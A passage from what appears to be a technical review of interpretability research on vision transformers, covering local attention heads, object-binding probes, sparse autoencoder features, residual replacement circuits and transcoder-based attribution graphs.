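It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary ViTs. The model is small, and its average pooling may reward agreement between patches in a way that a CLS token would not, since CLS can collect evidence from patches that never agree. The penalty may also produce circuits that normal training does not. Murphy compared heads only in models with bottlenecks, so the comparisons don't show whether an unmodified ViT has a repetition head.

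### Heads that read neighbouring patches

Ordinary ViTs have heads that read from nearby patches at a fixed offset. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) studied ViT-B/16 models trained in six ways, including with labels, with captions and by reconstructing hidden parts of images. For each head, they shifted every patch's attention map to put that patch at the centre, then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Some heads attended almost only to the patch itself, some to a round neighbourhood, and some along a row or column. Others attended to a spot next to the patch in a fixed direction, such as just above it. All six models had these "offset local attention heads".

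Walmer and colleagues argue that such heads are necessary because a ViT, unlike a convolutional network, has no built-in way to check whether one feature lies directly above another. A head that attends symmetrically around a patch can detect that two features are close, but not which is on top. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is only descriptive because they did not disable the heads to see what the models lost.

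Other studies also found that position largely determines where some early heads attend. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) found that lower-layer heads have similar attention patterns across images, while the patterns of higher-layer heads depend on the image's content. In a ViT with 32-pixel patches, *AttentionViz* (2023) reports patches in layers 3 and 4 that attend to their entire row or column.

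ViTs attend over long distances even in their early layers, so they do not simply process images from local to global. According to *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), lower layers attend both locally and globally and the highest layers only globally. Walmer and colleagues found many long-range heads in the first layers of all six models. The average attention distance fell around layers 3 to 6, then rose again in models trained with labels, captions or contrastive learning (which matches different views of the same image), but models trained by reconstruction kept many local heads through the last layers.

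Neighbour-reading heads have a larger role in the "composition circuits" hypothesis, which is modelled on induction heads in language models. Induction heads continue repeated sequences, so after A, B, …, A, they predict B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains the two steps. In one layer, token B attends to the token before it and stores a copy of A. In a later layer, the second A uses that copy to find B and retrieve it. One layer isn't enough, because B and the second A initially have no information in common.

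In the proposed ViT version, an early head collects information from the patches surrounding a central one, and a later "composition head" moves the relevant features into the central patch's token. An MLP could then detect the combination, for instance the green diagonal and the curved edge of a grasshopper's head. This hypothesis is untested. The only evidence for it is attention maps from a single model, which show local bands in early layers and broader patterns in later ones, and no one appears to have identified a composition head.

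The analogy with induction is also incomplete, because the circuit may not need a second head. A head that attends to neighbours already copies information from them into the central token, and the MLP in the same layer could combine the features. For the circuit to work like induction, the later head's attention would have to depend on the earlier head's output. Activation patching could test this by changing only that output and checking whether the later head's attention changes.

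### Which patches belong to the same object

Reading from the patch above is useful only up to a point, because that patch may belong to something else. Cognitive scientists use the term object binding for the grouping of features into objects, and several recent studies look for it in ViTs. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a probe to tell from two patch tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ whether they lie on the same object:

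$$p(\text{same}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x_i^\top W x_j + b).$$

On photographs from the scene dataset ADE20K, the probe classified 90.2% of pairs correctly in DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Its accuracy was 84.2% in a supervised ViT, 82.9% in CLIP, and only 76.3% in MAE, a model trained to reconstruct hidden patches. In a test image with two identical red cars, the probe distinguished the cars in DINOv2's middle layers but increasingly merged them in later layers, where tokens seemed to group by class.

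Early heads that follow contours may supply some of this information. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) drew coloured blobs and slid one patch of the outline out of line with its neighbours. Certain heads, mostly in the first four layers, attended to that patch much more when it continued the outline than when the same pixels were rotated. They then trained probes to detect whether patches belonged to the same object, using images of two identical blobs, and replaced the outputs of the five most contour-sensitive heads before the probed layer with their averages. In at least one layer per model, this typically reduced the probe's performance more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones, and the difference was larger than when they ablated random heads. They call the result "somewhat preliminary", and it concerns what a probe can decode, not what the model predicts.

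Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses the information about which patches belong to the same object. At layer 18 of 24 in DINOv2-Large, they isolated the part of each token that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained a segmentation classifier on the altered representations. The overlap between its predictions and the true regions fell from 44.1% to 39.2% mIoU for object classes and from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects. DINO's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When they replaced each patch's part with the average over its object instead of shuffling it, the score for individual objects rose from 35.1% to 37.0%.

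These changes are in the expected direction, but shuffling any sizeable part of the tokens might do harm, and shuffling an unrelated part would show how much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the probe cleanly separates object membership from other features, and that they have not shown a causal link to performance on downstream tasks. The probe's scores also correlated only weakly with the next layer's attention weights, at 0.16 and 0.20 in two middle-layer examples.

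The 90% accuracy also hides large differences between pairs. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's estimate for two patches of the same object changes with their distance $d$, and fitted

$$P(\text{same}\mid d) = a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c.$$

For DINOv3 on COCO, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. On ADE20K, accuracy for same-object pairs was 97.5% on objects of two to four patches and 61.6% on those of 64 or more. The part that does not fade with distance, $c$, seems to reflect class. The probe wrongly joined two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two of different classes. Plain similarity between tokens accounted for less than half of this gap. Singal made no interventions, but the pattern suggests that much of what the probe detects is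 whether patches are nearby and similar, and that only the remainder is whether they belong to the same individual object.

*Objects as Addresses* (2026) removes both shortcuts. It compares pairs of patches on one object with pairs split across two objects of the same category, keeping the distance and direction between the two patches exactly the same. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random same-object pair ranks above a random different-object pair (0.5 is chance). On held-out photographs, residual stream similarity scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight ViTs, while the best query, key or attention comparison in each model scored 0.62 to 0.81. Value vectors preserved category better than individual identity.

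These heads seem to distinguish two zebras more by where their patches attend than by what the patches contain. Patches on one zebra tend to attend to a common region, which the paper calls their attention address. In DINOv2, a person's head and torso had similar addresses although they look different. Pixel-identical copies of a zebra had different addresses, and when a copy moved, its address moved with it.

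The test also casts doubt on the idea that MAE lacks object binding. Singal's probe performed barely above chance on MAE (an AUC of 0.54), but attention in one MAE head separated individuals with an AUC of 0.81, the highest of the eight models. MAE may hold the information in a form that a probe on the residual stream recovers poorly from natural images.

To find out what sets the address, *Objects as Addresses* examines one DINOv2 head, in layer 10 of 12 (counting from 1). Part of each key depends on the patch's row $r$ and column $c$. A query's interaction with that part gives every location a score,

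$$F_i(r,c)=a_1r+a_2c+a_3r^2+a_4c^2+a_5rc,$$

which can peak over one region of the image. In 215 photographs containing several people, the researchers took a patch on person A and changed its query just enough to give it the five coefficients of a patch on person B. The head's attention shifted from A towards B. An equally large change that preserved the coefficients left it mostly on A. The same kind of edit reversed the preference of the selected head in six of the seven other models.

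This is direct causal evidence about where a head attends, but not about the model's final answer. Later heads that distinguish individuals still attended more to person A after the edit, so the model doesn't seem to depend on this one head to identify which person a patch belongs to.

The patch tokens together hold far more information than CLS about which features belong to which object. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, could decode almost all of this information from the full set of patch tokens, but less than half from CLS.

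### Comparing one object with another

Some tasks also require patches from different objects to exchange information. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ViTs to judge whether two small objects had the same shape and colour. In a harder task, each image contained two pairs of objects, and the model had to decide whether both pairs showed the same relation ("same" or "different"). The objects lined up with the patch grid, so the researchers knew which tokens belonged to which object.

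In a CLIP ViT-B/16, object patches first attended mainly to other patches of the same object, and this attention peaked at layer 3 in the paper's numbering. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simple task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between the pairs peaked next. In the final layers, object patches attended mostly to the background.

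Interventions support this division into a perceptual and a relational stage. Lepori and colleagues replaced only the colour information in an object's tokens with colour information from another image, leaving the object's shape intact. In the early layers, this changed the model's judgment accordingly. From layer 5 onwards, it worked no better than chance.

For the harder task, a probe was also trained to find directions for "same" and "different" in the tokens of each pair. At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair made the model treat it as non-matching. Adding the "same" direction to a matching pair had little effect. In deeper layers, the judgment remained easy to decode, but changing it no longer reliably changed the answer, presumably because the model had already used it and only a copy that didn't affect the output remained.

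Not every model shows the two stages, and the evidence comes from models fine-tuned to compare simple objects. An ordinary image classifier may have little use for such comparisons. DINO showed no clear sequence on the harder task, and neither did a ViT trained from scratch on the simple one. Adding a training loss that rewarded attention first within objects and then between them raised the from-scratch model's test accuracy on the simple task from 76.5% to 93.9%. On the harder task, that loss alone left accuracy at chance. Accuracy reached 94.1% only with a second loss that made the model store shape and colour separately, so the order of attention helped only when the tokens also held suitable information to compare.

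## Features in patch tokens and the circuits that link them

To compare two objects by colour, a ViT has to represent colour separately from shape. Such separate properties are hard to find by examining single neurons, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes one that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests for polysemantic neurons by sorting a neuron's example images into two clusters and measuring how much the clusters differ in meaning.

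"Entanglement" can refer to polysemantic neurons or to patch tokens that hold information about the whole image. These are separate problems, because a token can represent only its own patch and still use the same neurons for "green" and "round".

### Separating features with a sparse autoencoder

A patch token in ViT-B/16 has 768 coordinates but probably has to represent many more visual properties than that. It can if each property has its own direction in the 768-dimensional space and only a few properties are present at once. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, write this assumption as $a = zD$, where $a$ is the token's vector, each row of $D$ is a direction, and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one direction in the token. There are many more directions than coordinates, any two are nearly perpendicular, and almost all entries of $z$ are zero.

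For example, three neurons might have activations $(1,1,0)$ for a donut patch and $(1,0,1)$ for a carrot patch. The first neuron is 1 for both, so it can't distinguish them on its own. Now let the donut direction be $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and the carrot direction be $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$. The donut patch's dot product is 1.41 with the donut direction and only 0.71 with the carrot direction. Keeping only the larger number identifies the donut, and multiplying the donut direction by 1.41 gives back the original vector.

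A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such directions from a model's activations. The TopK version computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})\big),\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

Here $x$ is a token's residual stream vector, and $z$ has one entry per feature, with several times as many features as $x$ has coordinates. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction $\hat x$ is a weighted sum of $k$ directions plus a constant. Training minimises

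$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \alpha\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon\|^2,\qquad \epsilon = x-\hat x,$$

where $\hat\epsilon$ is an attempt to reconstruct the error $\epsilon$ from features that have stopped activating. This second term, with a small weight $\alpha$, brings such dead features back into use.

The training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, but it does not require those features to mean anything to a person. It also assumes that each token combines a few separate features, which is only approximately true. Fel and colleagues trained a dictionary of 32,000 features on DINOv2, with eight active per token, that explained over 88% of the variance in the activations. But they found that the feature directions were less perpendicular than the theory requires, and concluded that the tokens are partly dense, meaning that a few separate features do not fully describe them.

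### 6,600 features labelled by hand

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by researchers at Yonsei University, used TopK SAEs to study features throughout a supervised ViT-B/16, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers trained an SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using all tokens, including CLS. They chose dictionary sizes that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Deeper layers, except the last two, generally needed more features or a larger $k$ to reach this level.

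They first checked whether features were easier to interpret than neurons. In a blind test of 640 features and neurons per layer, raters looked at the images and patches that activated each one most and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it was interpretable. Both the researchers and 16 students without experience in the field rated features clearly higher than neurons in every layer. Features in the middle layers scored lower than those in early or late ones. Some of them represented things that are hard to put into words, such as the narrow space between two objects or a vanishing point.

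The researchers then labelled 200 features in each layer of each model, 6,600 in total. That total implies 11 layers per model, numbered 0 to 10, so they seem to have left out the output of the twelfth and last layer. In all three models, features for colours and lines were common in the early layers, and features for object parts and whole objects were common in the later ones.

Features in early layers looked uninterpretable in earlier work partly because of how researchers displayed them. Such a feature may be active in a single patch, and that patch shows what it detects much more clearly than the whole image does. For example, one layer 0 feature detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits inside one patch. One would expect this after only one attention block in which to combine neighbouring patches. A layer 5 feature responds to the foreheads of many different animals, even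 though they look quite unlike each other.

Two groups of features resemble ones already known from other networks. One group is curve detectors, a classic finding in convolutional networks. To look for them, the researchers drew synthetic images with curves of varying angle and curvature in each patch, then plotted each feature's highest activation against the angle. In the second layer of the supervised ViT, each curve detector responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered all angles.

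Position detectors respond to a place in the image, whatever it contains. To find them, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity depends on position:

$$I = \frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\left[f_p\log\frac{f_p}{f}+(1-f_p)\log\frac{1-f_p}{1-f}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the number of patches, $f_p$ is how often the feature is active at position $p$, and $f$ is how often it is active overall. $I$ is zero if the feature is equally active at every position. The researchers counted features with $I$ above 0.05 as position detectors. Detectors in early layers covered single patches, rows or columns, and those in deeper layers covered broader areas. Together they covered the whole grid. Fel and colleagues also found that in DINOv2, information about position shrinks to roughly two dimensions in the later layers.

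### Other evidence on how features develop with depth

People who expect simple features in early layers and complex ones in late layers may label them accordingly, but other methods give similar results. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) automatically labelled the MLP output neurons of four ViTs. For each neuron, an algorithm chose from 20,000 common words the one that best fitted the images that activated the neuron most. Colours dominated the first layer and almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants became dominant in the late layers.

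Early layers also had more neurons that shared a label. In the first layer of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons had the label "green", while in late layers most labels appeared once or twice. The number of different labels per layer roughly doubled from the early to the late layers. ResNet50, a convolutional network, followed the same general order, even though its architecture limits early layers to local information and a ViT's does not. The method can miss features that no single neuron represents, and it analysed only the neurons whose labels fitted best, about 40% of the total.

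With linear probes, the researcher decides in advance what to look for, which avoids the problem of naming features. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained probes on the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16 (counting the embeddings as layer 0). One probe predicted whether a patch contained an object boundary, and another how far away the patch's contents were. Average precision for boundaries reached 0.817 by layer 3, close to its peak of 0.833 at layer 5. In a ViT with random weights, it stayed around 0.60. The distance probe was only slightly better at layer 3 than in the random network, but it improved sharply at layer 4.

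The reported distance error was the same at layers 5 and 8, 0.0875 (about 88 centimetres). Sanghavi places the best distance result at layer 8, two to three layers after the peak for boundaries, but the delay seems shorter because layer 5 did equally well. Distance and boundaries both became harder to decode by layer 12, where boundary detection was barely better than with random weights. The last layers apparently discard or overwrite spatial detail that the classifier doesn't need.

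Features become more complex in later layers, but not necessarily larger. In the examples in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (2024), the early layers of a ViT had both patch-sized and image-sized concepts, and so did the late layers.

The CLS token seems to acquire class information late. Olson, Hinck and colleagues trained SAEs on the CLS token at all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). In the early layers, CLS was very easy to reconstruct but useless for classification. At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many dissimilar ones. By layer 36, there were 90 features that each covered all the ImageNet classes in a larger category, such as whales or woodwind instruments.

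In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compared CLS features across layers and training checkpoints in a ViT-Tiny. When the layer where a feature was easiest to detect changed, the new layer was usually an earlier one. Most of these shifts happened early in training, and the deeper layers settled before the shallower ones. Of the 825 features they examined from the first epoch, 70 were specific to one class, compared with 461 of 1,406 from the last. They studied a single small architecture and did not repeat the training with other random seeds.

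### How reliable a single feature is

The general order of features is better supported than any particular feature, because two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points usually learn partly different dictionaries. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), often fewer than half the features appear in both, although frequent features with a clear meaning tend to do so.

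A convincing label does not prove that a feature reflects something the model learned, either. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights could get high scores from automatic interpretation, even though few of their features recurred. In vision, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32 with untrained SAEs. Some rarely active features in layers 3 and 9 were visibly clearer than those from the untrained SAEs, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) found features for dogs, mountain landscapes and crowds with SAEs trained only on a CLIP model's responses to random noise. These directions probably reflect something in the model, but an SAE's features depend less on its training images than one might assume.

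This matters for circuits because they are described in terms of individual features. A graffiti feature in one dictionary may be split in two or merged with another feature in a different dictionary.

### Scoring and selecting connections

The Yonsei researchers' residual replacement model joins the separate dictionaries into one graph. Each node is a feature in one layer, and edges connect features in adjacent layers. Each layer also has a node for the SAE's reconstruction error $\epsilon$, so the graph accounts for information that the features miss. The graph only records how features after one layer affect features after the next, whereas circuits of attention heads and MLPs represent the components themselves. Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLPs, produce a different kind of graph that shows the MLPs' computation explicitly.

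An edge's importance is an attribution patching estimate. For an upstream feature $u$ and a downstream feature $d$,

$$I(u\to d)=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\;\frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}\,\frac{\partial d_j}{\partial u_i}\,(u_i-u_i'),$$

where $u_i$ is the activation of $u$ on token $i$, $u_i'$ is its median over the dataset, and $m$ is the class logit minus the mean logit of all classes. Each term estimates how much $m$ would fall if $u$ on token $i$ returned to its median and this affected the output only through $d$ on token $j$. The double sum then reduces all pairs of tokens to one number per edge.

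To build a circuit, the researchers start in the last layer and pick the $k$ features that matter most to the class. In the layer before, they pick the $k$ features with the strongest total connection to those already selected, and they repeat this back to layer 0. Earlier methods ranked each upstream feature by its effect through all downstream features, which can select a feature that matters to the class but is only weakly connected to the rest of the circuit.

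Computing every token pair separately would be very slow. If we treat the factors $\partial m/\partial d_j$ as constants, we can sum $\frac{\partial m}{\partial d_j}d_j$ over all tokens and differentiate the total once, so each downstream feature needs one backward pass instead of one per token. This made the calculation about 200 times faster, and computing a circuit for one image takes a few seconds.

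Gradients in ViTs are also noisy, partly because of attention and layer normalisation. The researchers adapted LibraGrad, a method that blocks or rescales some of the backward gradient paths. After this correction, the contributions of the inputs and bias terms add up exactly to the output. They also had to treat the standard deviation in the SAE's own normalisation as a constant, much as Gandelsman and colleagues did with the final LayerNorm when they decomposed CLIP's logits.

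### From contrast to curves

The target $m$ can be the activation of a feature instead of a class logit, and the same procedure then finds the earlier features that produce it. The researchers tried this on a layer 3 feature in the supervised ViT that responds to the upper half of a curve. In the resulting circuit, colour contrast features in layer 0 combine into a line detector in layer 1. Line detectors combine into a simpler curve detector in layer 2, which combines with further line detectors to produce the layer 3 feature.

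Researchers had found that the convolutional network InceptionV1 learned the same steps, from contrast to lines to curves, despite its very different architecture. DINOv2 and CLIP also had circuits that combine lines at different angles into curves.

Position detectors also combine across layers. A layer 3 feature for the left side of an object draws on a broad position detector in layer 1, which draws on two sharper ones in layer 0. The circuit includes the error node of layer 2, so part of what produces the feature remains unidentified.

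### A Granny Smith apple, layer by layer

To show how features lead to a class, the researchers traced one image of a Granny Smith apple through the supervised ViT, keeping three features per layer. In layers 0 to 5, most of these features represent green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they respond specifically to round fruit. A feature that activates only for Granny Smith apples appears in layer 9 and persists to layer 10, where it contributes the most to the class score.

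Many edges in this circuit carry a feature forward. For each feature, the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction was always in the circuit. For most pairs of layers, the strongest edges joined the most similar features. One exception was between layers 3 and 4, where two layer 3 features had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with a layer 4 feature. Their sum had a similarity of 0.62, which suggests that they combine to form it.

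Another exception was between layers 8 and 9, where features for green and round fruit lead to one for Granny Smith. The researchers note that the error term seems to play a large part there, so the named features leave out much of the step that should explain how the model recognises this apple.

The other examples follow a similar progression. For a tabby cat, features for fur texture and whiskers come first, then an eye, then the face and stripes. CLIP's circuit for a wall clock starts with features for the background, followed by the numbers in layer 6, the tick marks in layer 7 and a round clock in layer 8. Each of these circuits describes one image, and the researchers note that images of the same class may use different circuits. When they compared larger circuits with 100 features per layer, two images of the same class shared more features in the later layers than in the early ones,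 while images of different classes shared few features in any layer.

### How well the circuits account for the model

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 ImageNet validation images. They define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the score with only the circuit intact, $m(G)$ the score of the full graph, and $m(\varnothing)$ the score with every feature at its median. They measured this for circuits of many sizes, from no features to all of them, capped each value at 1, and report the area under the resulting curve.

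| Faithfulness (%) | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features, earlier selection method, ordinary gradients | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features, new selection method, ordinary gradients | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| Features, full method | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

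Correcting the gradients helped more than the new way of selecting features did. In all three models, feature circuits were far more faithful than neuron circuits built with the same method. But the 94.1% figure summarises results for circuits of all sizes, so we can't read it as the faithfulness of a diagram with three features per layer.

The comparison with neurons may also be less decisive than it looks. The neurons here seem to be the coordinates of the residual stream, and nothing in the architecture encourages these to have separate meanings. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They found that circuits made of hidden MLP neurons, each of which passes through its own nonlinearity, were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the MLP's output coordinates. With a better gradient method,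 about 200 hidden neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on a grammar task, and they matched SAE features. If the same is true of ViTs, a circuit may not need an SAE, though it would still contain neurons that are hard to interpret.

The researchers also tested whether the circuits were necessary by replacing the selected features with their medians and leaving the rest of the model intact. This removed almost all of the class score (99.6% or more by the same area measure). But random circuits scored between 78% and 90%, so this test doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones very well.

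A circuit can preserve the output without correctly describing how one feature leads to the next. To check the links, the researchers set the circuit's features in one layer to their medians and measured how much its features in later layers fell. The average drop, which they call causality, was 54.5% in the supervised ViT, 54.8% in DINOv2 and 53.8% in CLIP. Random circuits scored between 31% and 36%.

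So a little under half of the later features' activation remained after the earlier ones were removed. The remainder must come from features outside the circuit, from the error terms, or from parts of the model that stay the same for every image. The edges show real influences, but a feature with three arrows pointing at it usually has other sources. This score also covers circuits of many sizes, and a diagram with only a few features per layer could score lower.

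A method originally designed for convolutional networks illustrates the difference between causality and faithfulness. It chooses neurons for their effect on the next layers. When the researchers applied it to ViT features, its causality was equal to or slightly better than that of their own method (57.2% in the supervised ViT), but its faithfulness was only 56.3%.

### Freight cars and graffiti

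A more practical way to test a circuit is to check whether it can reveal that a model relies on the wrong evidence. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls a feature spurious if it often appears with a class and a classifier has learned to associate the two, although one doesn't imply the other. The feature is harmful if it alone can make the classifier predict the class. For instance, ImageNet classifiers may label a photograph of an empty bird feeder as a hummingbird. The paper identifies 322 such features in 233 ImageNet classes and collects images that show the feature without the object.

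The Yonsei researchers took seven classes with known spurious features and built a circuit for each from a single image. In the freight car circuit, layer 9 features for a container, a wheel and graffiti lead to the "freight car" feature in layer 10. The researchers then ablated one feature for each class, such as graffiti for the freight car, eucalyptus for the koala and a water jet for the fireboat.

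The AUC measures how well the class score separates images of the real object from images with only the spurious feature. Ablation raised the average AUC over the seven classes from 0.854 to 0.904 and barely changed ImageNet accuracy, which went from 0.849 to 0.848. SpuFix, the correction method of Neuhaus and colleagues, reached an AUC of 0.917, but it uses all the training images of a class. Ablating one feature found in one image achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement.

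Unlike the gradient scores, this ablation intervenes on the model, and it shows that the features matter beyond the image used to find them. But the researchers knew what to look for in each circuit, so the test is weaker evidence that the method can find unknown biases. It would also help to know the effect of ablating the wheel or container features instead.

### What averaging over patches hides

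All these circuits describe each feature by its average activation over the image's tokens. Suppose a green apple covers 40 patches, and "green" and "round" are active on all of them. In another image, a red ball covers 40 patches and a lawn covers another 40. The average activations of "green" and "round" could be the same in both images, although only the first contains anything green and round. The Granny Smith circuit shows that the two properties contribute to the apple feature, but not whether they have to be on the same patches or, if they were not, which attention heads combined them.

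The researchers averaged across tokens partly because neighbouring patches often have similar features, so they expected most interactions between individual tokens to add little. Averaging also kept the graph small enough for a person to read and made the fast calculation possible. The researchers acknowledge that some interactions between tokens may be important, particularly those with CLS, and that their method captures attention and MLPs only indirectly. The gradients pass through both, so the edges include their effects, but the circuit does not identify them.

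Averaging over tokens seriously limits what we can learn about how CLS gathers its evidence. The average treats CLS as one token among 197, so it barely distinguishes a feature that has just reached CLS from one that has spread to another patch. Where a feature is active can also be part of its meaning. Fel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on DINOv2 use "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the object they help to recognise. An average shows that such a feature is active, but not that it is inactive on the object.

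*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), a robotics study, gives some idea of how much information averaging can lose. It replaced activations in a robot control model with SAE reconstructions. In the part of the model that produces actions, the robot still succeeded in 83.6% of attempts, averaged over layers, when each token had its own code. When one averaged code was copied to every token, success fell to 8.9%. In the last four layers of the part that processes images and text, averaged codes still allowed 60–85% success. The comparison with the residual replacement model is imperfect, because controlling a robot probably depends more on exact positions than recognizing an apple does, and the residual replacement model averages activations to describe a circuit, apparently without feeding the averages back into the ViT. Still, the result suggests that averaging may do less harm in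 late layers than in early ones.

Part of the lost information could be recovered without extra computation. The diagrams already show where in the image each feature is most active, but not which of those patches affected the next feature. In the fast calculation, one backward pass gives a separate gradient for every upstream token $i$, and the method adds these up only at the end. Keeping them separate would show which patches supplied a feature, but not which patches received it, because the method sums over $j$ before the backward pass.

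## Circuits traced through sparse replacements for the MLPs

The residual replacement model connects features before and after a whole layer, so each edge combines the effects of the attention heads and the MLP. To trace a circuit through the MLPs alone, researchers use transcoders, which are wide, sparse networks that each learn to imitate one MLP and can replace it in the model.

### How a transcoder makes an MLP traceable

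Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a "round" feature before an MLP and an "apple" feature after it. In ViT-B/16, "round" affects "apple" through 3,072 nonlinear hidden neurons. Patching or gradients can measure this effect in one image, but it may differ in another because the neurons respond differently. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature in one text. Measuring that effect doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature.

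A transcoder looks much like a sparse autoencoder but has a different target. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises $\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$, where the second term keeps most features inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector $f_{\text{enc}}$, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector $f_{\text{dec}}$, which it writes into the residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, an earlier feature $s$ contributes

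$$z_s\,\big(f_{\text{dec}}^{\,s}\cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t}\big)$$

to the activation of a later feature $t$ on the same token. If "round" has an activation of 2 and the dot product is 0.4, it adds 0.8 to "apple". Only the activation depends on the image. The dot product is fixed after training, so we can list every earlier feature that could activate "apple" without running the model. This requires treating layer normalisation as a fixed scaling. It also describes the transcoder, which may reach the MLP's output by a different route.

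Features can also reach other tokens through attention. In the notation used earlier for attention heads, what head $h$ carries from token $j$ to feature $t$ on token $i$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\;f_{\text{enc}}^{\,t\,\top}W^h_OW^h_V\,\mathrm{LN}(x_j).$$

This is the same calculation as a patch's direct contribution to a class score, with a feature's encoder vector in place of the class direction. It depends on the attention weight, so it has to be computed separately for each image.

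Transcoders don't seem to be harder to interpret than sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison on the language model Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 autoencoder features. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared the two in FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images, using the same architecture and training set-up for both except for the training target. At equal sparsity, the transcoders reconstructed the MLP output as accurately as the autoencoders, or slightly more accurately, in all six configurations.

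It is less clear that transcoders improve on the MLP's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features in language models are essentially MLP neurons. In the practical range of 10 to 100 active units, one published set of transcoders accounted for more of the model's computation than a sparse selection of neurons did, but TopK transcoders did not. The TopK result fits Arora and colleagues' finding that hidden neurons can form small circuits. The two ViT studies below relied mainly on TopK transcoders, and neither reports a comparison with neurons.

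### Attribution graphs and features that write to many layers

An attribution graph puts these contributions together for one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the usual form for language models. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the input embeddings, the transcoders' reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the weight

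$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ sums all linear paths between the two, including those through attention heads. To make these paths linear, the researchers hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for that input. They also add back the reconstruction errors, so the graph's output matches the model's exactly. That match doesn't prove that the graph and the model work in the same way, which is why Ameisen and colleagues also perturb features and check whether later ones respond as the graph predicts.

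Graphs with one transcoder per layer can become very large, partly because similar features recur in many layers. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) lets one feature write to several layers instead. Its features still read from a single layer, but they help to predict the MLP output there and in every later layer:

$$\hat y_j=\sum_{i\le j} z_i\,W_{\text{dec}}^{\,i\to j}.$$

Here $z_i$ contains the feature activations at layer $i$, and $\hat y_j$ is the predicted MLP output at layer $j$. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices instead of 12. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model with their largest CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. They left out prompts where the model was wrong or very confident.

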